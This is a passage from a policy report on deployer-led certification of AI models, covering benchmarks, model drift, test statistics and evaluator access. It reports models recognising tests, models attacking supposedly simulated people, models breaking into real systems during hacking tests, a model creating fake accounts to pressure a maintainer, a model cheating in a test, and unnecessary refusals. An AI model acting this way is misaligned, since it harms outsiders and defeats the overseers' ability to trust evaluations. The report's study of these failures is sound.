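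Suppliers have since become more involved. At its 2026 trade show, the GSMA made the leaderboard part of a wider programme, Open Telco AI. The chip makers AMD and Nvidia contribute computing power and tools to the programme, and AT&T contributes models (GSMA). In November the GSMA and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, signed a letter of intent built around the programme. *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the letter is not binding and has no funding or timetable yet. Operators clearly want the tests the GSMA runs, but the only consequence of a model doing badly in them is a low ranking.

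### Banks, large companies and an insurer

Banks have mostly written shared precautions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a framework that lists the risks of using AI, such as leaked data and manipulated prompts, and matches them with controls. Banks such as Morgan Stanley and Citi support its work, as do Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell AI services to banks. A bank can write the controls into its supplier contracts. However, the framework has no pass-or-fail test for models.

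The Data and Trust Alliance consists mainly of large companies that use AI. When it launched in 2021, its members included Walmart, Mastercard and American Express, along with IBM and Meta, which also build models. It began with 55 questions about bias for companies that sell hiring software, and a system for scoring the answers. It later wrote standards for recording where data come from. A questionnaire costs little to run and gives buyers something to negotiate with, but it relies on the seller's own answers.

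AIUC-1 is an insurance-linked standard for AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a start-up whose early investors included a co-founder of Anthropic. Applicants are usually companies that sell agents, often built on another developer's model. An outside auditor checks the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. The first approved auditor was Schellman, whose chief executive asked who would audit the auditors under the White House accord.

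In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained insurance for them based on its certificate. An applicant that fails the tests may pay more for insurance or get none, and whoever carries the risk has a reason to want honest tests. However, the start-up behind the certificate earns money when more agents qualify, and a policy covers only the harm it names.

AILuminate tests general chatbots for harm to outsiders more directly than the other schemes do. It belongs to MLCommons, a consortium that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies fund as members, with academics in its working groups. AILuminate is therefore a mixed scheme, not one run only by deployers. The first version, released in December 2024, used 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and weapons that kill indiscriminately. MLCommons kept half the prompts secret so that developers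 could not train for them.

The grade MLCommons publishes depends on how often a model gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference built from small open models. If the reference gives such answers 4% of the time, a model that gives them between 2% and 6% of the time is "good", and one below 2% is "very good". "Excellent" requires less than 0.1%. A "good" model is therefore about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a hospital. The test covers what a chatbot says, not whether it could carry out harmful acts. MLCommons also cannot stop a model from being sold.

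| Scheme | Who pays | Developers' role | What it examines | What failing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Members, including some start-ups that share revenue | Founding partners and advisers | Little directly; mostly writes guidance | At most a lost sale |
| Joint Commission certificate | The hospital that applies | None in awarding it | A hospital's management of AI | The hospital gets no certificate |
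| Open-Telco | GSMA and contributors | Supply models, data and computing power | Competence at telecom tasks | A low ranking |
| FINOS | Banks and technology companies | Members | Nothing directly; lists risks and controls | Nothing |
| Data and Trust Alliance | Member companies | Some are members | Sellers' answers to questions | At most a lost sale |
| AIUC-1 | The company that applies | An Anthropic co-founder invested | An agent and its seller's controls | No certificate, and perhaps no insurance |
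| AILuminate | MLCommons' members | Members | Chatbots' answers to hazardous prompts | A low published grade |

Open-Telco and AILuminate, the two schemes that publish comparable scores for general models, both depend on developers or other suppliers. None of the seven schemes combines independent testing of models with a joint rule against buying models that fail.

### How much power do deployers have?

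Most of GSM's first operators were national monopolies, and they bought from at least ten competing manufacturers. AI deployers are numerous and buy mainly from three developers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists measure market concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. These three shares alone give 2,770, and under American merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The shares have probably shifted in the year since, but buyers of the most capable models still have few suppliers.

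Deployers also find it harder to switch AI providers as they build a model into their work. Deutsche Telekom, which backs the GSMA's benchmarks, now uses OpenAI's technology in live calls, network automation, customer care and internal tools (de Looper, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*). If a new OpenAI model failed a test, the company could stay on the old version for a while, but replacing OpenAI altogether would be much more expensive.

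A made-up example shows roughly how large a boycott would need to be. Suppose 40 deployers each pay a developer $10 million a year, and a strict test would delay its next model by two months. If the model would bring in an extra $8 billion a year, the delay would cost the developer about $1.3 billion in revenue. Losing all 40 customers for a year would cost it only $400 million, so it would rather lose them. The group would need more than 133 members of that size before losing them cost the developer more than accepting the test.

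Competition among developers could make a smaller group effective. If one of the three developers accepted the test, it could win the group's business from the other two, perhaps for good. The group would do best to negotiate with all three at once and reward the first to agree. This works better for a test that costs a developer little than for one that might stop a profitable release.

Buyers have changed a developer's conduct at least once. In early 2023 several large banks restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT, partly over fears about confidential data. That March OpenAI stopped training on data that business customers sent through its API unless they opted in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later explained that customers clearly did not want their data used for training. The buyers did not need a consortium, because each wanted the same change for its own protection. As of December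 2026 no organised group of deployers appears to have made a developer change or withhold a model because of danger to outsiders.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model. Such a model gives deployers an alternative to the three large developers, and their testers can examine it without permission, just as IIHS can buy a car from a dealer. Deployers can also adapt it. AT&T trained its own version of Google's open model Gemma, and that version got the best score on the GSMA's test of network faults in version 2.0. In July 2026 AT&T unveiled a newer open telecom model, which it is training with AMD and help from the GSMA (Le Maistre (2026), in *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model*).

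These alternatives are most useful for narrow tasks. A phone company that needs help with network faults can credibly threaten to leave a large developer. A bank that wants the most capable general agent has less choice, because the best open-weight models are some months behind. AT&T is also less clearly an independent deployer now that it has its own model in its trade association's ranking.

A purchasing rule does little to control open-weight models themselves. The developer may earn nothing from deployers who download its model, so it loses little if they refuse to use it. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can also download it, and can often remove its safeguards. If a consortium finds a serious fault after publication, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

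### Models that nobody sells

Deployers have even less influence over models that developers keep for themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

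Buyers cannot boycott a model that its developer uses only internally. The developer can still profit from the model by having it write code or do research, and an accident or theft could harm people who were never the developer's customers. Developers might respond to a strict test for models on sale by keeping more models internal, although that would at least prevent misuse by the public.

Deployers could instead set conditions for the developer, much as NESAS examines manufacturers as well as their products. A consortium could refuse to buy anything from a developer that did not let an auditor check how it contains its unreleased models. Members would then have to be willing to give up a model that had passed every test because of an unreleased one that they could neither buy nor examine.

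## Measurements of whether AI models can be tested as phones are

Even for models on sale, a purchasing rule depends on the quality of its tests. Type approval of GSM phones rested on four assumptions: later phones would match the tested samples, a written specification defined correct behaviour, a second laboratory would get much the same result, and a phone would behave the same whether or not it was being tested. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well each assumption holds for AI models.

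### How often models change

A bank usually reaches a model through an *endpoint*, an internet address where its software sends requests. The provider can change what runs at that address without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

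*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The method detects shifts in a model's output but not whether they affect safety. Some of the changes may have been harmless, but others were drastic. In one case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI noted this in its public changelog, but engineers at a bank using the model might not see the notice.

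In the larger study, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. A deployer can avoid such changes by downloading the model and running it on its own computers. A deployer using a closed model can often request a fixed version, but only until the developer retires it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable.

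When a model is updated, the old version's results are a weak guide to the new one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents in 40 simulated work situations where they are under pressure to reach a target and might break rules to do so. It compared older and newer models from nine product lines. The rate of misconduct fell in five lines and rose in four. Only two of the changes were too large to attribute to chance. The rate rose from 40% to 63% between two versions of xAI's Grok, and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

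Refusal rates also rise in some new releases and fall in others. On 141 biology prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) found no real difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered. It was no better at catching harmful requests, so a hospital's researchers would have lost some answers without any gain in safety. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that, among other releases, newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than older ones.

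*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) provides some evidence of stability, finding that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families, even over several generations. Its examples include fairly old open models such as Llama 2, so the finding may not apply to the newest ones. A developer's record is probably a reasonable basis for deciding which models to test first.

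The software around a model can also affect its safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work on a task. Two barely changed average safety scores. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered them by 7.3 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, that scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Part of the effect came from the scaffold dropping the multiple-choice options when it split the question. But a deployer's own software could have the same kind of flaw, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

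If 40 deployers each used a model in five different ways, a consortium would have 200 configurations to test, which would cost $40 million at $200,000 each. A cheaper plan would be to treat the model like one of GCF's certified radio modules and test only what each deployer adds. The consortium could also make its certificate lapse when the model changes. The study of 53 endpoints put the cost of hourly monitoring for such changes at about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

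### What safety benchmarks measure

A phone that transmits at 4 watts breaks a written limit. The nearest equivalent for AI models is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks of language models' abilities and safety. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Harmlessness is a typical contested term. Only 53% offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

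*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know well, with prompts fixed in advance. About 79% rely on a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a rude reply and a recipe for poison as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

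Two benchmarks that measure the same kind of safety should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, dropping eight of the benchmarks from the main analysis. Rankings on benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, agreed consistently. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety topic often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content gave nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings.

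Scores on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with other tests of bias. In a typical question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "the man" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the score does not separate the two. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers publish with a new model.

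They do not treat weak agreement as proof of bad design, because safety may consist of several unrelated things. Some benchmarks also did well. Tests of refusal and of excessive refusal gave strongly opposed rankings, as they should if one rewards caution and the other penalises too much of it.

Scoring can affect a benchmark's results even more than its questions do. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models to the questions in five safety benchmarks based on developers' usage policies, then scored all the answers with each benchmark's method. All five rows below use the same answers to the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, so the differences between them come entirely from the scoring.

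| Scoring method | What it treats as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | An answer that seriously violates a usage policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | An answer with specific harmful details | About 12% |

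The safest and least safe models kept their places whichever method Khan and Hadfield-Menell used. Models in the middle changed rank, especially those adapted for a profession. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions, and another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. A test can therefore screen out the least safe models fairly reliably, but banks and hospitals would often be choosing among models whose rankings are the least reliable.

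Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning, where the right answer depends on context. A consortium of deployers could avoid some of this disagreement by writing narrow rules for its own uses. For example, it is easier to agree on whether a bank's chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another than on whether it "protects privacy".

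### Three failures in a thousand

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 1,000 prompts and gets three dangerous answers, a failure rate of 0.3%. The usual shortcut for the margin of error adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives a range from −0.04% to 0.64%, which includes impossible negative failure rates.

The Clopper-Pearson exact method calculates the lowest and highest true rates that could plausibly produce three failures. If the true rate were 0.06%, three or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.87%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. A deployer that handles a million similar requests a year could therefore expect between about 600 and 8,700 dangerous answers.

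| Failures | Trials | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.20% to 0.43% |
| 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.27% to 0.34% |

A second laboratory could easily find eight failures instead of three by chance, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

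A perfect score on a short test also doesn't show that a model never fails. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no misconduct in 80 runs, two in each of the 40 work situations. The researchers counted each pair of runs as one independent trial, and with only 40 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 8.8%.

These intervals account only for the random selection of test items, but models also give different answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often small models switched between refusing and complying when researchers repeated a request. The average flip rate was 7.8% when the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, was zero, and 19.4% when it was 1.0. A single run gave the same verdict as repeated runs 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends repeating each prompt at least three times, which is an easy remedy.

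Question format also affects measured safety. Gringras asked the same questions as multiple choice and as open questions, and the results differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model could score 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% without them. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the gap reflects both the format and the scoring, and doesn't necessarily mean the model changed.

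Careful design can reduce this disagreement. In the study of misconduct at work, the AI models that judged the agents' behaviour reached an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. A consortium could also borrow from phone certification, where equipment makers validate each test case before anyone relies on it. It could keep a few open models with known faults and require every laboratory to reproduce their failure rates, within the margin of error, before testing anything new.

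### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test does not help if a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute measured this *evaluation awareness* in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

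Anthropic's own figure is lower but measures something more specific. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company looked for internal signs that a model's suspicion of being tested had influenced one of its choices. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

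Neither figure is a rate of cheating, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much, or in which direction, that suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. Without that estimate, a buyer cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

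Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.2% of runs. They could try to examine only the runs in which the model suspects nothing, but there would be just 40 of those in 1,000. Finding no misbehavior in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8%, and the situations that don't arouse suspicion may be unusual.

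Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because a model may decide that nothing in a test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often attacked people in simulated tests because it believed, for invalid reasons, that they were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Suspicion therefore reduces the value of a passed test more than that of a failed one, particularly where a model would gain by hiding what it does.

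### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen deliberately built test recognition into the diesel cars it sold in the United States from the 2009 model year. Software in the cars detected an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

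Road tests exposed this, and stricter limits in the same laboratory test would not have. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, so the road test could distinguish a compliant car from one that cheated.

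Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year after the measurements were published in 2014. It admitted installing the software in September 2015, only after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The European Union added road tests to its approval procedure in 2017.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, using a short list of clues. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from clues its developer has never identified, so investigators cannot find an equivalent line of code as proof. Measuring what the product does in ordinary use carries over to AI models better than searching for such code, because ordinary use contains fewer signs of a test.

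### What outsiders can see

Outside testers usually have little time with a model before its release. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer and could also read the model's reasoning. By contrast, the specialists at Britain's Huawei centre worked on one company's products for years.

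Some outside reviewers don't test the model itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its comments but kept all their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

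Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for giving testers deeper access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests might appear harmless until its release. Testers who can examine a model's internal activity have some chance of detecting evaluation awareness even if the model's output never mentions it. Anthropic's 43% came from this kind of evidence, which an outsider with access only to the public product could not have collected.

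The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose pilot with Google kept the questions secret from the developer, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits. The first is close to today's outside assessments, with limited time and access. The fourth would be continuous and designed to withstand deliberate deception, so that governments could rely on it for a treaty. The institute recommends the first level as a minimum for all developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. If certificates stated the level, readers would at least be less likely to mistake a three-week test for a thorough one.

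A deployer normally sees less than any of these auditors. It has its own requests, the model's answers and a record of any tools the model used in the deployer's systems. It does not see the training records, and it can see the model's internal activity only if the model is open-weight. The developer may show it only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Records of real use

Deployers do have the equivalent of Volkswagen's road test in their users' conversations. Suppose 40 deployers each handle a million conversations a month, or 480 million a year in total. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about 480 times a year. A test with 10,000 prompts would have only a 1% chance of triggering it at least once.

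Deployers also learn what happened after a model was used. A hospital can find out whether a doctor followed a model's advice and whether the patient recovered, and a bank knows which customers complained. The developer may have records of far more conversations but seldom knows what happened after them.

These records would also make tests more realistic. When a new version arrives, a bank could remove customers' details from last month's requests and give them to the new model. Ordinary requests should be harder for the model to identify as a test than invented emergencies. The records would also help the bank weight results by how often each topic comes up. In a public collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used, sexual content appeared in about 6% of requests and self-harm in 0.05%, so equal refusal rates on the two topics would imply very different numbers of unsafe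 answers. A bank's requests would have a different mix of topics, which it could measure only from its own records.

Finding the faults would be difficult. If an automatic monitor wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would raise about 480,000 false alarms in the example, or 1,000 for every real fault. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Privacy law and competition would limit what deployers could share, but deployers could pool fault counts without exchanging conversations.

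Records of use are least helpful for the gravest harms. A person who wants help with a pathogen is unlikely to ask a bank's chatbot, and the records begin only after release, too late to prevent a first disaster. They are more helpful for faults that recur and that a developer can still fix. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often tried to persuade users on extreme topics. Google was told that year, and the latest version tested did so much less. The model's endpoint had changed twice while the test was being designed, so a certificate for the first version would soon have been out of date, but a buyer would probably not have wanted to keep that version.

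### Accidents during tests

A phone laboratory can put a handset in a shielded room so that its signals do not escape. Several AI tests in 2026 were not contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

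Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few test laboratories could scan that many transcripts, so they would need to catch such incidents as they happen.

The UK AI Security Institute's accident was different because it had deliberately given the models internet access, to match what a real attacker would have. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 attempts by seven models in late July. Nine of those ten attempts were among the 43 made by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*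 (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

The Institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the Institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was also resuming most of its work. If a well-funded government laboratory with several years' experience needed those changes, a new commercial one probably would too.

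An accreditor of AI laboratories would therefore have to check containment as well as competence. It could try to reach the internet from inside the test network, check that someone is watching the tests live, and time how long staff take to stop a run. It should ask who else uses the same test software, since one supplier's mistake can affect many tests. The laboratory would also need insurance or other money to compensate outsiders, because testing an AI model can itself harm them.

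Configuration errors can spoil results as well as cause damage. UK AISI describes another hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the Institute's own test systems, and this set off a security alert. A less persistent model would have failed, and a laboratory might have recorded that as a lack of ability. An accreditor could guard against this by requiring a person or a reference model to solve each test first. Containment problems are harder to fix, because cutting off the internet makes a hacking test less like a real attack and gives the model another reason to suspect it is being tested.
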